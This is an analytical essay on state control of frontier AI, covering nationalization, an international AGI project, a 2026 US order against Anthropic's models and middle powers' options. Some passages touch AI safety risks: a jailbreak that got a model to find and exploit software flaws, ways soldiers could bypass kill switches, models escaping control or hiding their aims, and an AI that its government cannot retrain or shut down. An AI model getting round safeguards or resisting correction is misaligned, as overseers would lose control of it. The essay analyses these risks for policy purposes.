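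*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes a takeover only if the two companies fail financially. National laboratories would do the research, and public utilities would run the data centres. The laboratories would stop pursuing AGI and competing to train ever larger models. This would reduce the danger from racing far more than a state-run race to superintelligence would, though other companies could keep racing. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open and transparent. If that included publishing the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards.

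The R Street Institute replies that public ownership would replace experiment with political favours, weaken the United States against China and give officials power over what AI tells people. It says the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. The objections about innovation matter less to people who think frontier AI is advancing too fast. The objection about political control is harder to answer, because officials who can overrule a steel company to save jobs could also overrule an AI lab that wanted to pause.

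### An Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed an international alternative in a January 2026 Forethought note, modeled on Intelsat. The United States and a small group of other countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. Members voted according to how much they had invested, so the United States had a majority at first. Intelsat replaced its temporary founding rules with permanent ones in 1973, and the American share shrank as other countries used the network more.

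The nine founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but he leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. Other countries, including China, could join later. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without permission.

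| Who holds the shares | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other members, including companies | 23% |

Votes would be allocated by shares, but companies couldn't vote. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine).

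The two-thirds vote threshold may restrain the United States less than it seems. If companies bought all 23%, countries would hold 77% of the shares, and the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The real limit would then be the need for five other founders to agree. MacAskill's summary includes that condition, but his draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so anyone using the draft would need to add it.

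He also proposes physical limits to stop the United States from seizing the project once it has AGI. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have kill switches for the project's data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. These measures would work less well once the model was in use, because a data centre normally has to decrypt them to run it. American soldiers could then copy the model or disable the switches in the data centres on American soil.

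MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible way to manage the arrival of superintelligence. He values a temporary monopoly because it would let the developers slow down or pause for a few months at critical points, and he would accept AGI arriving sooner in return for that control. Besides the concentration of power, he mainly worries that such an organisation would be very unusual and might be slow and make bad decisions.

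The main advantage of MacAskill's project over a national merger is that it would limit any one country's power. It would also give allies a reason not to build competing projects. But the American government would have to accept the limits. MacAskill suggests that allies could persuade it by offering money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment. He admits that many such threats look unlikely now, but says they would become more plausible if leaders expected an intelligence explosion.

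The Intelsat comparison is weakest for the period after AGI arrives. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with lasting arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The United States needed foreign partners to run a satellite network because an international call needs a ground station at each end. A country that had seized a superintelligence might no longer need partners by the time talks on the lasting arrangements began.

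The proposal also leaves the race with China unresolved. One participant in the Forethought discussion thought the case was probably stronger for combining American and Chinese projects than for merging American labs, because the US government can regulate American companies but nobody can regulate both countries. Another replied that the two countries would be very unlikely to agree, and a third expected each to keep spying for a secret project of its own.

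Under MacAskill's proposal, countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some of its models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty, as long as they stop training frontier models. This offer is more credible than the one Aschenbrenner would make to China after an American victory, because China would know the terms in advance and several governments would have to break the promise together. But China would still depend on the goodwill of American allies. A kill switch under China's control would be a better guarantee, but MacAskill expects the United States would refuse even to accept China as a founder.

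## American state control in practice: the 2026 order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models within a few hours, although the United States has neither merged its leading labs nor joined an international project. The government owned none of the company and did not ask Congress for new powers.

### From a voluntary review to an export ban

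In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an executive order on reviewing such models before release, but in May it called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had phoned President Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that a "voluntary" review could become de facto licensing, in which companies need government permission in practice though no law requires it.

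Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing.

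A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models that night. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*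 (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented.

Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but he did not explain why these two models were a threat. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested older models, including one from China's Moonshot AI, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but it also reports that testers from the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

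On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls.

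At the time, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, and two White House offices asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request before an American model's release. OpenAI complied, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. But it wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

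### Licensing without published rules

Critics on the left and right concluded that Sacks's worry had come true. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described a licensing regime that was involuntary in practice. Adam Conner made the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI could legally have refused to limit its launch, but the government had just shut down a competitor's best models. Conner argued that no company could treat a request as optional under those conditions.

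The argument is persuasive for June and July. It is harder to assess for the stronger models American labs have released since, because the government has kept the rules secret. Officials finished the review framework by 1 August but did not publish it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents in September, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that all 30 records it had found were exempt from disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), one of them is the seven-page framework.

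In a later Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Conner asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. If the framework ended such sharing, one fewer independent body would examine dangerous models.

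The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, another legal publication, argued that courts would quickly block any mandatory licensing not authorized by law. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export rules are a poor fit for the June order. A Biden administration rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

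None of this helped Anthropic in June. The company complied immediately, and the dispute was over in 18 days. A company that faces criminal penalties and will need the government's goodwill for its next release has little reason to spend months testing the law in court.

### What the order did to the risk

The shutdown probably did little to reduce the danger from Fable 5. It kept the model from the public for 19 days, but if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have found the same flaws with models that stayed available. Defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that American allies also lost some of their cyber capabilities.

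Delaying a model's release is more useful when no other available model can do the same harm, because defenders can then use it first. But the government gets the model 30 days before other trusted partners do. Suppose attackers can download an equally capable Chinese model five months after an American lab finishes its own. Banks and power companies would have five months to repair their software if the lab gave them its model immediately, but only four if the government had it alone for the first month. The review would then help attackers unless government agencies used that month to find flaws and pass on the repairs. Trump's order sets up a clearinghouse for this work, so the outcome depends on how quickly the clearinghouse operates.

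Government testing could reduce the risk more than the delay. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says early access may help agencies find dangerous uses before a model's public release. It also warns of gaps if developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details of many models in government systems could also attract thieves. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and a large amount of computing power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* makes a longer-term case for the order, arguing that a government with a working test for dangerous models already has the hardest part of a future mandatory system.

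For now, the test covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that hid its aims from its developers, would not be reviewed if it was mediocre at hacking. The June framework also does nothing about internal use before release. A lab can use a model internally for months, including to help build the next one, and the model could escape human control during that time. The export controls briefly restricted internal use by requiring licences for foreign employees, but an employee's nationality doesn't affect whether a model is under control.

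The lack of published criteria makes it harder for companies to prevent the next dispute. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that banning a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. It has since proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these measures. Secret standards could also discourage people from reporting flaws, since a researcher who has seen one report lead to everyone losing access to a model may hesitate to send another.

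The most serious drawback of state control is the political discretion it gives the government. The Royal United Services Institute's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes decisions about access to frontier AI moving out of open politics. Conner imagines the government secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or approving one company's model and blocking its competitor's. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over limits on military uses of its models, so some observers suspected the order was revenge. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the new system arbitrary. The evidence does not show whether fear of hacking or the earlier quarrel mattered more. But if the rules had been public and a court could have reviewed the decision quickly, the government would have had to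 show its reasons.

Conner thinks another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that Congress should allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional veto. Anthropic also supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. Such a law would keep most of the safety benefit and remove much of the risk that a president could use control over AI releases to reward friends and punish enemies.

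The consultancy RANE warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. The shutdown also gave other governments a reason to build their own models, since the US government had just switched off an American one without notice. A few well-funded national projects could add more danger to the AI race than the June order removed.

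### The Genesis Mission

The government also has an AI programme of its own. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, that put the Department of Energy in charge of a national effort to use AI in science, which the order describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The department is supposed to link its national laboratories' supercomputers, data and robotic facilities into one platform, and use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate experiments. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. Overall, the department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

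The order included no funding. The department announced more than $320 million for related work in December 2025 and another $293 million in March 2026. The total is just over 1% of what Alibaba promised to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Solstice, the largest computer planned for the national laboratories, will have 100,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, while Anthropic alone announced a deal in October 2025 for up to a million of Google's AI chips. The department also relies on private labs for frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among 24 organisations that signed cooperation agreements with it in December 2025.

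The Genesis Mission is a national AI project because the state funds and directs it, but its aim is not to build AGI. The order establishing it sets goals in science and energy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The project could still contribute to an intelligence explosion if its agents became good at AI research or chip design. A later president could also use its computers and staff to start a frontier project, though that project would need far more chips to compete with AI companies.

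The programme probably has little effect on catastrophic risk at present. Biology needs the most care, because data and robotic laboratories that speed up the search for a vaccine could also help someone design a pathogen. The order requires security measures and user vetting, which are easier to enforce at a national laboratory than on a public website. The comparison with the Manhattan Project may do more harm than the research, because a Chinese official could conclude that a programme on fusion and new materials is the secret race that some Americans have been calling for.

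### Restraining labs or replacing them

A state that restrains private labs avoids some of the dangers of building frontier AI itself. It does not have to regulate itself, or keep all the country's models in one place where spies could steal them. The companies can also object in public. Anthropic published its disagreement with Lutnick on the day his letter arrived, while Rotblat had to leave Los Alamos without telling his colleagues why.

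The June order also weakens the argument that a government needs its own project before it can promise a rival that it will stop. Washington has shown that it can make a private company withdraw its best model in an evening. But Anthropic could have kept training a successor, and China would have had no way to check. A promise to stop would also require inspections and control over training and internal use.

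Restraint requires expertise, however, which a government may find hard to get without building anything. Vinh Nguyen, a senior fellow for AI at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in its *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the hardest part of the June order is defining which models it covers. The Genesis Mission could help if scientists who work with advanced AI every day also tested it for dangers, which they could learn to do without building a superintelligence.

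### Proposals to slow the frontier

Some people inside the labs want restraint to start well before release. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Such tools would address the gap in the June framework, since the most dangerous stage of automated development could take place entirely inside a lab.

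Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out his plan for legislation in November. Frontier labs would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

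The waiting period would slow the race directly, unlike the White House accord of September, which Gan did not expect to change the labs' incentives to hurry. If five successive models each waited 90 days, the three racing labs in Gan's example would take about 33 months instead of 18 to get from automated coding to AI that beats top experts. Under the common rule in that example, they would take 69 months. Amodei's rule could therefore give safety researchers much more time, though the labs might rationally agree to go much slower. The real delay could be shorter, because labs could keep improving older models during each wait.

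Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's December report *AI leaders beg*. He meant that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The worry is reasonable because Anthropic already has a leading model and can pay for evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. A compulsory wait might also protect its position by stopping a rival from using one breakthrough to race ahead. But a rule that applies only to much stronger models would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and leave smaller developers alone.

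The same criticism applies to the existing secret framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out when it previewed the rules. Large companies can therefore prepare for requirements that smaller competitors have never read. Congress could reduce this advantage by publishing the thresholds, paying for some of the testing and giving Anthropic no say in who passes.

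A self-interested proposal for a slowdown can still reduce the risk of catastrophe. The stronger objection is that two 90-day waits could use up a six-month American lead over China. The waiting period would be easiest to defend if China adopted a similar one, and both countries would then need tools to check what happens inside each other's labs. The employees' letter asked the government to start on such tools in July, so that they would exist before either country had to rely on them.

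## Middle powers: a shared frontier project or smaller national models

When the US government shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, allied countries lost the model too and had no say in the decision. That weekend Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worked out in *The Moonshot* what they would need to build a frontier model of their own. His argument depends mainly on two premises: that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that no ally can rely on the United States for access to it.

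Leicht expects some readers to treat his essay as a plan to send to their superiors, and others to read it as an argument that the idea is hopeless, given what it would require. He leans towards the second reading and predicts that "none of this will happen."

### What the project would need

No middle power could pay for the project or withstand American pressure alone. Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would risk their relations with Washington now. The United States would try to lure members away one at a time, for instance by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls. He therefore wants members to hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start, with no way to take them back if they leave.

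The project would be structured like an American lab, with about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other staff. Each government would appoint a senior politician to deal with the project, but officials would stay out of the technical work.

| Item | Leicht's estimate over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres to hold them | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support, such as cheaper electricity and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
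| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up at American labs | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the coalition's existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Rented and repurposed computers until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of American AI coding agents | $3 billion |

The items add up to about $500 billion. Leicht says his figures for chips could be far off but are probably the right order of magnitude. If all went well, the project might release a frontier model about two years after its launch. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he guesses that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and the American labs further ahead.

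The hardest part would be getting the chips, which come from NVIDIA. If Washington restricted exports of frontier models, it would be unlikely to let allies buy the chips they need to build their own. The coalition would have to threaten to withhold things that American chipmaking depends on, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Leicht hopes that NVIDIA would then lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. He calls this a highly risky bet because it uses up the coalition's best leverage on protecting the project.

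### How strong the two premises are

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht says the first premise depends on how quickly AI's discoveries can be put to use. If a company needs 24 months to get a new product off the production line, learning which material to use a few months before its rivals hardly matters. The head start matters much more once AI also speeds up testing and manufacturing, because each improvement then feeds into the next. So the premise is already plausible for hacking, where a few months are enough to find and exploit flaws, but weaker for most of industry.

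On the second premise, he says in the same interview that the Fable shutdown is a "red herring", because Americans lost the model as well. This is too generous to Washington, because the order restricted only foreign nationals, and a company able to check nationality could have kept serving Americans. But the models were back in less than three weeks, which is too short an interruption to justify spending $500 billion.

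### Whether a fast follower is useless or unnecessary

Leicht argues against building a fast follower, a model some months behind the frontier, even though it would cost less than a frontier model. If the United States restricts access to the best models, a fast follower won't protect a country from those who have them. If access stays open, the country can buy it and save the cost of development.

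He also distinguishes two ways of following the leading developers. A developer can do everything the leaders do but more slowly, which costs nearly as much and produces a worse product. Or it can learn from the leaders' released models, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheaper, but it works only as long as the leaders keep releasing their best models.

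The dilemma is convincing if access is either permanently closed or permanently open. It is less convincing if access is temporary, partial or uncertain.

During a temporary closure like the one in June, a country could keep its hospitals and ministries running with either a follower or a Chinese model that anyone can download. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American model does work worth 100 a day to a country, its own follower 75, and the best foreign open model 70. In a closure, the follower would add only 5 a day over the open model, but it would add 75 if no foreign open model were available. A follower is therefore useful mainly if a country loses access to American and Chinese models at the same time, or for work that its government wouldn't trust to a Chinese model.

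In a partial closure, Washington might sell ordinary models abroad but keep the best hacking models for its own agencies. Leicht's argument mostly holds in this case. If the public models were eight months behind the secret ones and the follower's model four months behind the public ones, the follower's model would be a year behind those of the attackers it was meant to stop. For uses other than cyber defense, the country could buy the public model.

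A follower could still weaken threats to cut off a country's access to American AI. If losing access would do the country 100 units of harm without a substitute and 40 with one, the threat loses more than half its force. Leicht concedes that followers weaken American leverage a little, and that they help where data is too sensitive to share. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, not a big public project.

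Uncertainty about future access gives a government another reason to support followers. A follower is poor protection against a lasting closure, but it makes a later frontier project easier to start, because a government can't quickly assemble engineers and data centres once the closure begins. Leicht's own project would take over staff from companies such as France's Mistral, which have spent years following the frontier, so without these companies it would start with fewer experienced people.

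### The Oxford blueprint

Seven months before Leicht's essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more hopeful plan. Its 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, think that mid-sized economies can reach the frontier by pooling their computing power, researchers and data. They would bet partly on new, more efficient methods, whereas Leicht wants to copy the one method that has worked.

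The blueprint makes the task look much cheaper. It projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's figure for chips and data centres is more than 13 times the cost of that cluster. Much of the difference is because the blueprint prices only one run and one cluster, while a lab may pay for several of each in a year. Leicht also counts the chips for experiments and for the AI agents that do much of a lab's work.

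The blueprint points out that 87 of the 100 most cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. The figure overstates how many would be available, because it would include a French researcher with a well-paid job in California. People can also be highly cited for older work without knowing how to train today's largest models.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a project that fell short would still be worth having. The blueprint describes the investment as "not all-or-nothing", because even then the project would attract researchers and leave behind useful data and infrastructure. Leicht thinks it would not be worth having. He is probably right about sovereignty, and the blueprint says that only models competitive with the frontier would reduce dependence. By-products could justify spending a few billion dollars, but not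 $500 billion, most of it on chips that will soon be out of date.

### What Europe has started

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint research lab, the European Future AI Initiative, with the European Commission. It starts with more than €1 billion, according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Private partners, including the German company Schwarz Digits and the American chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The governments plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, or 0.4% of the number in Leicht's plan.

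The lab will be a non-profit committed to open science, and it will look beyond large language models for ideas that are too long-term for investors and too demanding for universities. Leicht considers such research a long shot, because a lab with far more chips is likely to find any better method first. Openness adds to the problem, because if European researchers published a breakthrough, American and Chinese labs could immediately apply it on a much larger scale.

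Timing is another difficulty. The Centre for Future Generations expected a launch in early 2026 in its *Frontier AI initiative*. The lab should now begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. On 30 November 2026, an EU envoy quoted in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) said Europe had 12 to 18 months to do so. By that estimate, the lab would have about five to fourteen months left when it starts.

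Europe's plans for data centres are larger but mostly unfunded. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories" worth €30 billion. Only about €1 billion of that was committed, and the chips would still be American, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid to catch up*.

Many European experts would rather secure access to foreign models. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), whose supporters include the Nobel-winning economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager, covers both options but concentrates on access because of the high cost of a European frontier project. The strategy puts the cost of a serious attempt at about €800 billion in the first three years, according to Nič (2026) in *Evropa a špičková AI*. Per year, that is more than twice Leicht's figure. The strategy instead aims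 for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*. The Oxford blueprint puts the EU's share at 5%.

The experts consulted for the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) likewise called models behind the frontier an "imperfect substitute" for the best ones and wanted Europe to work out what leverage it has.

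### Bargaining for access instead

Whether middle powers should build or bargain depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes four scenarios based on two variables: how fast the frontier advances, and how far the best systems are ahead of open or cheap ones. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has the motive and the means to restrict its best models. The table applies the two variables to the choice between a shared project and a national model.

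| Progress | Gap | Shared frontier project | Smaller national model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Most valuable, but hardest to achieve | Little protection |
| Slow | Large | Valuable, with more time to catch up | Adequate for routine work only |
| Fast | Small | Poor value, because cheap models keep up | Useful, but soon out of date |
| Slow | Small | Poor value | Good enough for most uses |

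For a government that doesn't know which future it faces, Winter-Levy and colleagues recommend control over a part of the AI supply chain that others can't do without. Such control helps in almost every future, and most in those most dangerous for middle powers. In *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House recommends four approaches, which also include specialising in part of the supply chain and aligning with one of the AI superpowers.

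One country's leverage may not be enough. ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, but it has given the Netherlands very little influence over American export controls, because Washington can retaliate through trade, finance and defence. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht by the Substack writer guywj, suggests that middle powers pool assets like ASML, bargain together for access to American models, and build their own only if that fails. The coalition could still break up under American pressure, but so could Leicht's, and trying to bargain first would cost much less than $500 billion.

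The drawback of bargaining first is delay, which could make the project more expensive. If each six months added $100 billion, a coalition that bargained for a year and then built the project anyway would pay $700 billion instead of $500 billion. On cost alone, bargaining first would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 29% chance of success. If the price rose to $1 trillion in that year, the threshold would be 50%.

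Leicht still prefers bargaining. *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), which he wrote with Dean Ball earlier in the year, argues that middle powers can compete best at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recommends offering American labs data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A country that could build a one-gigawatt site within one to two years might ask for each new model at the same time as American customers. The labs would then have a reason to defend these contracts in Washington. He would switch to the $500 billion project only if such deals failed and governments became willing to pay for it.

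Tom Davidson of Forethought also advises middle powers not to build frontier models, because catching up looks very hard. He argues that they should help the United States compete with China in return for continued access to frontier AI. He says they should also invest in the AI companies, build factories and robots that make AI more productive, and ask for kill switches on American data centres. If the United States refused them access, he thinks they should be prepared to supply chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

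If the allies carried out that threat, they could make the race more dangerous by strengthening the runner-up and shrinking the lead that might allow the American labs to slow down. Davidson's fallback plan, in which the United States designs its superintelligence to refuse to help crush middle powers, carries a different risk. For that promise to be binding, the American government would have to be unable to retrain the AI or switch it off, which is close to the definition of loss of control. Davidson acknowledges that this could seem insane to Americans and suggests limiting the promise to two years. Access to today's models does not require the government to give up control of its AI.

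### Four national models

National models behind the frontier cost a tiny fraction of what Leicht proposes. The first four below are free to download.

| Model | Country | Parameters | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Switzerland | 70 billion in the larger version | Built by public universities on the national supercomputer |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | 519 billion | Part of a programme worth about $380 million |
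| K2 Think | United Arab Emirates | 32 billion | Built by a state-backed university and the company G42 |
| Sarvam 105B | India | 105 billion | About $11 million in subsidised chip time for its developer |
| Planned EUROPA model | European Union | Not given here | Winner of an EU competition |

Apertus is the most open of them. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights, so outside researchers can study how the data affects the model's behaviour. South Korea's programme is the most ambitious. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to compete for computing power and other support, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It dropped two teams in January 2026, including the internet company Naver, which had used a component from a Chinese model.

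A national model can bring little independence. K2 Think's developers, for example, built it on a model from China's Alibaba, while India's Sarvam trained its own from scratch. The European Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model fluent in all 24 official EU languages, according to Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject*.

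Smaller national models get little of the safety testing that the leading American labs do. The Swiss team tested Apertus for toxic, biased and harmful answers. K2 Think's developers scored it 0.83 out of 1 for refusing high-risk requests, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. But such tests mostly measure whether a model refuses bad requests, not how much it could help someone who had removed its safeguards. Measuring that matters more when anyone can download the weights.

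The law often doesn't require extra testing for smaller national models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and requires extra testing, if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates that number by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then by six. For the larger Apertus model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

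### How a shared frontier project would change the risk

A shared project that never got near the frontier would waste a lot of money but hardly affect the race. One that succeeded would add a strong competitor, which in most of the race models makes everyone less careful. It could narrow the leaders' advantage even before it released anything. Leicht wants it to hire most of its engineers from American labs, partly for the labs' methods they would bring, and he calls this a more or less legal form of industrial espionage. But American leaders would probably mind a European success less than a Chinese one, so they would have less reason to take risks to prevent it.

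Any benefit depends largely on whether the new developer would be more careful than existing ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative blueprint makes responsible development one of the project's goals. The project would have no shareholders, several governments would share control, and its reputation might attract researchers who are uneasy about the current labs. Those labs might then improve their practices to keep their staff.

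Leicht's version has much weaker safeguards. The founders would have the freedom of a normal frontier lab, and the politicians assigned to the project would warn their governments when those governments were obstructing it. Governments that had borrowed $500 billion would also want a frontier model soon, and a project that starts behind its competitors is the least able to slow down. Members could protect some safety work by writing it into the founding agreement. If they reserved a tenth of the planned chips for it, that would be 300,000 chips, with about 26 times the computing power promised to the new European lab.

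The project would also give thieves another target. CFG expects that even Europe's much smaller initiative will attract spies. Suppose thieves have a 20% chance of stealing the best model from each of three American labs, and a 30% chance at a newer project with sites in several countries. Adding the project would raise the chance of at least one theft from 49% to 64%. The extra danger would be small while the project's model was well behind the others, and would grow as it caught up.

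The best argument for the project is that it could guard against a concentration of power. If an American president or a company took control of the most capable AI, a coalition of democracies with comparable AI could resist, and its engineers might recognise a hidden loyalty in an AI system that outsiders would miss. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship more than loss of control could reasonably support the project. But it would provide this check only if it succeeded, and only after several years, while it could affect the race much sooner. MacAskill's proposal for a project that includes the United States would add no competitor, though it would give the allies less independence.

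The project would also compete with a cheaper way to reduce the risk. Middle powers that control essential parts of the chip supply could use that control to demand outside testing, limits on automated AI research, or inspections that make a slowdown between the United States and China easier to verify. Leicht's coalition would use the same leverage to get chips for itself. The project would probably increase the overall risk unless it had binding safety rules and a good chance of reaching the frontier before the decisive period ended.

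### How smaller national models would change the risk

Most smaller national models add very little danger, because a terrorist would rather download a stronger Chinese one. That would change if Chinese labs stopped publishing their models' weights, or if a national programme overtook them, as South Korea's could if it reaches its target of 95% of frontier performance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht warns that an open model four months behind the frontier would give American defenders only four months before every terrorist group had the same abilities. Defenders already face similar pressure from Chinese open models, so a European or Korean model would add to it only if it was better.

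A government-backed model that became the strongest open one would also let DeepSeek release more capable models without special approval. Governments that pay for open models should therefore test them for dangerous abilities with the safeguards removed before publishing the weights, at least when a model comes close to the best open ones.

Smaller national models offer little protection from catastrophe. They can keep public services running when a foreign supplier cuts off access, but they can't match attackers who have frontier AI. They could also make a country more vulnerable if its government required power companies or banks to defend themselves with a domestic model that missed security flaws a foreign one would find.

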